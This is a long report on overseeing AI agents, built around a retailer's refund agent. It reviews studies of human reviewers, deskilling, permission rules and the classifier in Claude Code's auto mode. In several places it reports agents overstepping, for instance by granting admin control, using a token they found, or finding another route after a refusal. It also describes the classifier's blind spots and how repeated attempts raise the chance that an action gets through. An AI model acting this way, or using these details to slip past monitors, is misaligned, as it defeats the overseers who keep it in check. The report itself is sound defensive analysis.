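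*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position. A curriculum puts practice problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could plausibly help because practice on easier problems may raise the chance of a first success on a harder one, which gives training something to reward. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. Their models were small by current standards, and none of their tests involved an agent working through a business process, so the question is still open.

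Whether an agent can succeed at least once in 128 attempts matters less for refunds than for mathematics, because it gets only one attempt per customer. If the agent already checks the history in three attempts out of eight, training is good at getting it to do so every time. If it never checks, the retailer first needs to show it the step, in a skill or in examples.

### Where knowledge and procedure overlap

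Recalling a fact can itself take several steps, so knowledge and procedure aren't entirely separate. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical code 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model often gets such codes wrong when it answers at once, but does better when it first recalls the chapter, then the range of codes, then the code itself. On questions like this, an ordinary DeepSeek model scored 23.7 points below its reasoning version. Instructing both models to work down through the levels shrank the gap to 7.5 points, because the ordinary model already had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack.

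They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights on questions about obscure facts that it couldn't answer. They tested it on different facts, which appear often in public text but which the model had also got wrong. Its accuracy on these rose from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions raised it to only 0.96%. Training hadn't included the tested facts, so the model had apparently got better at recalling facts it already stored.

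Most of the gain came from repeatedly training the model on new answers. When the researchers fine-tuned it once on a fixed set of its own correct answers, it reached 2.4%. When they kept replacing those answers with fresh ones as the model changed, it reached 9.6%.

Ma and Hewitt found a similar effect with trivia questions, where reinforcement learning raised a model's recall from 60.1% to 70.0%. Gains on three other sets of factual questions were smaller, between 0.6 and 4.2 points. It isn't clear what the model had learned to do differently. Its reasoning didn't look consistently better, and it often just reached the right answer sooner.

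Testing the agent by adding the 14-day refund period to the input doesn't show whether the period was absent from the weights or only hard to retrieve, because the addition fixes the answer either way. For the same reason, the retailer rarely needs to know which it was.

### Who approves changes an agent writes for itself?

An agent that can revise its own instructions could correct the double refund overnight, but it could also decide that the history check wastes time. Research findings so far differ on how good self-written procedures are.

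In SkillsBench, three configurations also wrote their own skills before each task. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while skills that people prepared raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. In other runs, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or its content was wrong but stated with confidence.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. They tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks from six kinds of job. In the four kinds of job where skills made the most difference, skills written by a model beat handwritten ones in 37 of 52 comparisons.

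Differences in design explain at least some of the disagreement between the two studies. Belikova and colleagues had the skills written in advance and put them straight into the model's input, so the model couldn't overlook them, and writing them took no effort away from the task. The model then answered in a single step, without tools. The handwritten skills were also adapted from public ones and may have been a weaker standard than SkillsBench's. The results suggest that models can write useful procedures when the writing is a separate job. Neither experiment tested an agent that changes its own instructions while it serves customers.

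Belikova and colleagues also tested systems that revise skills from experience, and the results show why a company shouldn't accept a revision just because the score went up. One system's revisions raised scores by 14.9 points on the tasks it had practised on, but lowered them by 2.7 points on new tasks. In another experiment, skills for handling PDF files improved results in the job whose tasks had shaped them, but lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points when the researchers moved them between project managers' and data scientists' tasks. A refund procedure that the agent has refined on kettles might likewise do badly on clothes, where the usual complaint is about size.

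A company also needs people to judge the cases an agent learns from. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote skills from three successful runs and two failed ones. Agents that used these skills succeeded 75% of the time when the model was told which runs had failed, and 40% when it wasn't. An employee who marks a few wrong refunds each week may therefore improve the agent more than one who only edits the text it proposes.

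A sensible arrangement is to let the agent propose changes to its instructions but not put them into use. The person responsible for refund policy sees the exact wording of each change, the cases that prompted it and the test results, then accepts or refuses it. The agent isn't allowed to edit its own instruction file, for the same reason that it can't raise its own payment limit. A note about the format of tracking numbers could go through once it passes the tests, but anything that removes a check or makes payment easier should need a signature.

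Fraud is another reason to require approval for new rules, because an agent learns from records that include customers' messages. If a fraudster writes that managers skip the history check for loyal customers, the agent may wrongly pay that claim. If the reflect stage then turns the message into a rule, the agent will apply it to every later customer.

### Testing, recording and reversing a change

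Changes to an agent are easier to approve when people can read them. If a revision deletes the line "search the refund history before paying", an employee can see that and object. Reinforcement learning may also make the agent skip that search, but it does so by altering millions of numbers, so the employee can only discover the change by watching what the agent does. Even when the changes are in readable text, people are unlikely to review very long notes carefully. ACE's separate entries make the notes easier to review, provided that somebody also removes old ones.

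Changes to text and weights both need testing before release. Shaposhnikov and colleagues propose a method for testing a single skill. Software generates realistic tasks from the skill, an agent attempts them with and without it, and a model gives each result one mark for completing the task and another for following the skill's instructions. They applied the method to about 500 public skills, 1,000 tasks and 19 configurations.

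Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. A more practical concern is that the tasks and marking rules come from the skill itself, so an agent can score well by following a bad procedure. The retailer should also test on closed cases for which experienced staff have agreed the right outcome, using a dummy payment tool that records payments without making them. The sample should include double claims, ordinary damage and some cases unrelated to the change, to check whether the revision has broken something else.

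An agent can pass a small test and still have a high error rate. If it handles *n* independent cases without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Thirty error-free cases therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%, and the retailer would need about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

The retailer should also number every version of the instructions, and record who approved it, what tests it passed and which cases it handled. Belikova and colleagues' test software stores numbered versions of each skill, links every run to the version it used and can restore an earlier one. The retailer can reverse a bad skill by putting the old file back. It can reverse a bad change to the model's weights by restoring an earlier copy of the model, if it kept one, but it then loses everything else the model has learned since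 that copy. The next training run may also bring the fault back if nobody has corrected the checker.

Restoring the old version doesn't recover any money. If a faulty revision ran from Tuesday to Thursday, staff can use the version record to find the refunds paid and claims refused under it, but they still have to review them.

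## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

A company that has a person review an AI agent's work relies on that person to notice the agent's mistakes. The reviewer may be checking a $400 refund, a proposed change to the agent's instructions or a sample of closed cases. In experiments, reviewers miss many mistakes, and how many they miss seems to depend a good deal on how the review works.

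### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Engineers had automated these systems partly because they thought human operators were unreliable, but then left the same operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when something failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at this. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

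Someone who approves an agent's refunds is in a similar position if the agent is usually right. If 2% of the refunds are wrong and she checks 160 a day, she will see about three bad ones a day, with roughly 50 good ones before each.

Bainbridge also objects that companies install a computer because it decides better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more information than the operator can, she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for most refunds, which an employee could investigate herself if she had 20 minutes instead of three.

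*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, cites earlier research that found people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. That research also found that people can see a request without understanding it.

Many approval prompts also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handle users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, for example because the user had switched prompts off to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed (some reports belong to both groups). Prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.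 A similar prompt for refunds would be "Refund $40 for order 4471?", with no mention of the refund in March.

Employees also have other work to finish. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approval may come from habit or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If staff approve 99% of refunds because they have stopped reading the requests, a manager could easily conclude from the approval rate that the agent no longer needs checking.

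Even a refusal may not have the effect the reviewer intended. When a person denies a request, agents generally look for another way to do the task. This is useful if the reviewer objected to one particular file, but not if she objected to the task itself. For example, an employee who refuses a $90 refund because the claim looks fraudulent doesn't want the agent to send a $90 voucher instead.

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. It can lead them to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow the system's advice when other evidence contradicts it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. The bias is therefore worst when people have a lot to do, which suggests that telling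 reviewers to be more careful won't help much unless they also get more time.

### A test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic published the largest recent test of approval prompts in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

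The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, while testers who had seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. Auto mode's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The human testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

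Anthropic ran the study to support a product change it wanted to make, and users who stop approving every action can also get more work out of its agent. The testers had little reason to care about the code because it wasn't theirs, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own work has more at stake and is more likely to recognise the folder's name. But she also has deadlines, and she sees such prompts every working day. The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than real users, though it's hard to say by how much.

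The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts before it appeared. Any testers who clicked through everything would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner and been more likely to miss the command. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, since it fits the older research on warnings.

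Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands either. In normal use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of how well they catch mistakes, because 97% of the commands may be harmless. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer is known.

There is also evidence from real work, though it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so this isn't the rate for ordinary use. But the finding suggests that approval prompts don't prevent some serious harm outside the laboratory.

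Commenting on Anthropic's results, the developer Simon Willison found it easy to believe that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He would rather not give agents access to data or tools that could do harm. The retailer's $100 payment limit follows the same principle.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

The testers were checking commands they hadn't written, in code they didn't know. Specialists working in their own field might do better, and medicine has the most experiments on this.

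*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
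|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the mammogram study, experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced training protected doctors from automation bias in breast imaging, although it tested only 20 trainees. Both studies used simulated conditions, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, which would be an unusually high error rate for a real product.

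*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more favourable results. It covers 5,264 cases in which pathologists worked with an AI model's prediction on the screen. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after the pathologists saw the model's output in only 32 cases, of which 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

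One reason for the low harm is that the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. But the pathologists also seem to have resisted wrong answers much better than the radiologists did. If all 12 of the strict cases were among the 120 wrong predictions, the model misled the pathologists in about one in ten. The type of lung disease on a slide may be easier to check than the degree of suspicion on a mammogram. This would fit earlier research, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. The lung study also introduces the model it tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

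*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist's appointment. Doctors who used the chatbot wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who hadn't, which is evidence that they weren't copying its assessments wholesale. The trial didn't test whether they would have caught a mistake.

Refund reviews probably vary in the same way. An employee can check the date of an order in seconds, so she has a good chance of catching an agent's mistake about it. It is much harder for her to verify whether the courier or the customer cracked an item, so she is more likely to accept the agent's decision.

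### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Companies often assume that a person and an AI system together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as an effect size:

*g* = (average score of human with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

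An effect of −0.23 therefore means that the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. (Hedges' *g*, the version they used, also corrects for small samples.)

| Human with AI, compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The human alone, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

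On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The last two rows explain much of this. In one group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified photographs of birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

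As an agent improves, then, the same reviewer can go from helping to getting in the way. Suppose the agent gets a share *e* of refunds wrong, and a reviewer stops a share *c* of the bad ones but also wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. The share of wrong outcomes after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

With 1,000 refunds and an error rate of 2%, the agent alone makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of the bad refunds, as Anthropic's testers did with commands, lets about 17 through. If she also refuses 1% of the good ones, she adds about ten new mistakes, for a total of about 27. If she stopped 60% of the bad refunds, the total would be about 18, only two fewer than without review. These figures assume that every mistake is equally serious and every refusal is final. Review does better when a refusal only leads to a second look, or when the mistakes it stops are the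 expensive ones.

The meta-analysis has other limits. Results varied widely between experiments, and most tasks came from laboratories. About 85% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiments also predate current models. The comparison with "whichever was better alone" assumes that the company knows which one that is.

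Later trials with doctors look similar. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet access to it helped doctors very little. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores on treatment decisions, though they took longer and still didn't reliably beat the model alone.

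These experiments don't show that a company should drop human review wherever an agent has the better average, because they measure average performance on cases with known answers, mostly with no attacker involved. A reviewer who is worse than the agent at ordinary refunds may still be the only one to notice that 40 claims in one evening share a bank account.

### Review as reassurance

Governments often allow the use of an algorithm on the condition that a person makes the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that set out such policies, and argued that most of them rely on oversight that people can't reliably provide. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges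 frequently overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but often to detain people it recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Encouraging staff to disagree with the machine isn't enough, since they may disagree in the wrong cases. However, Green cites a study of a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of his examples involve predictions about people, which nobody can check when the decision is made. A refund reviewer has a better chance of being right because they can look at the order and the photograph.

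Green's other criticism also applies to companies. He argues that a promise of human oversight gives a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a system that isn't good enough. This promise also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line employee who approved its output but had little power over it. An employee who has to approve 500 refunds a day would be in that position.

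Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A retailer doesn't need public approval to buy refund software, but it could reasonably measure how many bad refunds its reviewers catch before it counts them as a safeguard. Green adds that if a system needs frequent overruling, the right response is to improve it or stop using it.

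### Does reviewing wear down the reviewer's skill?

Bainbridge also worried that operators who had only watched a process for years might no longer be able to run it, because people forget skills they don't use. She thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors wouldn't have.

The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795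 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the paper doesn't make clear how all the patients came to be in the group without AI. The paper also doesn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which can strongly affect what they find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the difference in sex can't explain the fall anyway, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination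 barely changed, so it isn't clear that the doctors missed the most dangerous growths.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, they followed more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even without AI, and the others didn't get worse. The study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

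*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that examinations without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of serious ones. Matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups of patients, so this is only a possibility. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to critics, described their own work as hypothesis-generating, which seems a fair description of the evidence on the question as a whole.

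In a letter printed under the original study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skill isn't always harmful. People practise a task less once a machine does it reliably, and can put the effort into something else. Losing skill becomes dangerous when they still have to take over if the machine fails or misleads them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it.

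Refund staff may be at greater risk than the doctors were. An endoscopist with AI still does the whole examination, while an employee who approves refunds may stop investigating complaints altogether, and new staff may never learn how. Fern Halper, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, sees this problem in call centres, where AI agents take the simple cases that junior staff used to learn from and pass on the difficult ones. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on refunds, but having each employee handle a few complaints a week from start to finish would be a cheap precaution.

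### When review works better

The most obvious improvement is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans but doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes. Anthropic hasn't published a test with dangerous plans, and an agent may not follow the plan that a user approved.

Cutting the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. If fatigue caused the entire drop to 5%, eliminating it would still leave reviewers missing about five in six. The content of the review has to change as well. Instead of 160 single refunds, an employee might see 15 unusual ones, each with the photograph, the courier's records and the customer's earlier claims.

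Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, so adding an AI-written explanation to the retailer's file may not help the reviewer. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. A fluent explanation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. The reviewer probably gains more from seeing the original evidence and what will happen if she approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether anyone can undo the action.

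Another approach is to have the employee read the complaint and the records and write down "pay" or "refuse" before she sees the agent's answer. Suppose she is wrong in 5% of cases, the agent is wrong in 2%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree in about 68 cases out of 1,000, and a colleague who looked at those would see 19 of the agent's 20 mistakes. In practice, the same misleading photograph may fool them both, so the colleague would see fewer of the agent's mistakes.

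There is little direct evidence for having reviewers decide first. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* reports that both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. These results don't suggest that deciding first solves the problem. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the work without an agent. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made things worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A retailer might therefore use this method only for large refunds and a small random sample.

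The retailer can measure how well staff catch mistakes by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the normal queue. The payment tool recognises these refunds and pays nothing if an employee approves one. If staff stop 40 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The planted refunds need to be as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes, or the test will overstate how many mistakes staff catch.

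Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, since they would no longer see 50 good refunds before each bad one. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The retailer could reduce that risk by telling staff that some cases are tests and revealing each one right after the decision. The retailer would have to test whether planted errors raise the share of real mistakes that reviewers catch.

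Giving people the decisions they are better at also helps. In nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, the AI and the person both worked through the whole problem and the person then chose. Only three divided the work in advance, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. For refunds, the agent could check dates, amounts and earlier payments, while an employee judges the photograph or speaks to the angry customer. Doing part of the job herself should make it easier for her to stay attentive and keep her skills.

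None of this will work if reviewers aren't free to say no. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, says the company has to name a person responsible for the decision, give her the authority to stop the process, and not penalise her for using it. This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result, but it is hard to see how review could work otherwise. If the retailer judges its employee by how many refunds she clears in an hour, every case she stops to investigate will count against her.

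## Can automated checks replace approval at every step?

Since people who approve every action often miss the dangerous ones, a company could have software check the actions instead. Automated checks can probably replace most routine approvals, but every kind of check misses something, so companies usually combine several.

Suppose a customer tells the retailer that a $90 coffee grinder never arrived and asks for a refund to a new bank account. The courier recorded a delivery, and the customer is lying. The refund agent accepts the claim and prepares the payment. The agent might still ask an employee first, a written rule might catch the payment, or a permission classifier might block it. If none of these stops the payment, the payment system could reject it, an employee could cancel it during a delay, or an inspector could find it later in a sample of closed cases.

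### When the agent stops to ask

The agent has read the complaint, the courier's record and the refund policy, so it has more information than most later checks use. It may notice that the customer and the courier disagree and hand the case to an employee. But this check fails if the agent sees no reason for doubt.

In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful because, on Anthropic's API, human involvement appeared to fall from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

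Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary. Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, but asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Most stops therefore seem to have been about how to do the work, not whether an action was safe. A retailer could test its own agent by giving it cases that clearly need an employee and counting how many it hands over.

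Adding an automated check can also make an agent less likely to stop and ask the user questions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current guide to Claude Code's settings, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The agent still asks when the user's request or a skill explicitly calls for it.

### Written permission rules

Ordinary code applies a written permission rule to allow an action, refuse it or ask a person. For example, the customer's story can't change the retailer's $100 limit, but the $90 grinder costs less than that.

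Rules catch only what their wording covers. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a rule requiring approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code. If the agent puts an option between the two words, the command does the same thing but the rule doesn't match. A retailer would have the same problem if its rule covered refunds but the agent could also issue store credit.

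A rule that code enforces also differs from one in the agent's instructions. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word file of instructions for coding agents alongside a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests without using a model. Three agents faced situations that encouraged breaking a rule, such as a service that refused their request while a forbidden route was available. Behind the gate, they tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three without the instructions and two with them. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests they made. Forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of the 45 runs with no gate and a file of neutral text.

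The instructions may have had some effect. In all five runs without the instruction file, one agent used an access token it had found, but with the file it tried only once, and the gate stopped it. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, most of the tests never ran the instructions without the gate, so the study can't show what the instructions would have prevented on their own. It is also a small preprint by one researcher.

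The instructions caused one problem by telling agents to add keys to guard against duplicate requests, even though the tasks didn't require them. One agent added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A retailer should therefore test a new safeguard on ordinary refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

### How auto mode checks an action

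A permission classifier can judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan, although organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law still start with manual approval. Claude Code handles each action in this order:

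1. It applies the written rules. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It allows most reading, and most edits to files in the project folder, without a further check.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most system commands, web requests and actions in other companies' software.

Edits in the project folder skip the classifier because developers can review them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the company, mass deletion of cloud storage, releasing software to customers, and merging a code change that no person has approved.

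Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. A model first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

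| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current rates may differ.

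In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a refund classifier might take an employee's message, "please sort out the grinder complaint", as permission to issue a refund.

In this design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic found that adding the missing material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without it, the classifier can't check whether the agent took a detail, such as an order number, from a real record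 or made it up.

A refund classifier built this way might well block a request to send $90 to a new bank account, because no employee had mentioned that account. But it couldn't determine whether the grinder had arrived, because it wouldn't have the complaint or the courier's record. The retailer could add the complaint, but the fraudster could then try to deceive the classifier too.

Having ordinary code fetch the relevant facts would be safer. Claude Code does this before commands that would discard unsaved work, by checking for unsaved changes and giving the classifier the result. The retailer's software could supply the delivery status and a record of the customer's earlier refunds.

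### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke. It can then look for a safer way to do the task, or ask the user. The user can clear many blocks, but only with a specific approval. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch of code that the agent may overwrite. In auto mode, no approval clears a block on leaking data. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code doesn't run the action.

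After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. This limit is useful because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to get past the classifier. If each dangerous attempt has an independent 89% chance of being blocked, the rate in Anthropic's test with paid testers, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

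1 − 0.89^*k*

That is about 30% for three attempts and 90% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier will probably block the same command again. But the agent may try a different command each time, so the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

A refund agent that runs overnight has no user to ask. According to Anthropic's earlier account, Claude Code ends an unattended run when it reaches the limit on blocked actions, but according to the current guide, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. A retailer should therefore set its own rule, such as setting the case aside for an employee after three blocks.

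### Does auto mode prevent harm in real work?

The main evidence from real use is Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 might be deleting records from a live database. Auto mode also had a lower rate of harm at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

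The comparison relies on a model's grades and covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. If Anthropic's systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of the flagged auto-mode sessions even if it was just as common overall. The manual sessions may also have included more tasks in which serious harm was possible, because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The result is consistent with the test with paid testers, but it doesn't reliably show how much harm auto mode prevents.

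Experience at customers' companies is harder to interpret. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions will include at least one block. To judge whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would need to know how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

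Anthropic's examples from its own offices are more convincing, though the company chose them. In one, the agent was going to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training runs. In another, a user asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control.

Outside firms ran adversarial tests. In one, the classifier still missed about 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. In another, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode.

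Anthropic says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Its engineers think the mode is clearly better than having no checks, but may be worse than carefully reviewing every action.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent. When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whichever model the user had chosen, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but Claude Code may use the same model as the agent if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Even different models from one company may have learned from similar data and misread the same situation.

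Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 20 bad refunds a day, and each of two classifiers misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than one bad refund a day gets past both. If they always miss the same cases, the second classifier adds nothing and four bad refunds a day get through.

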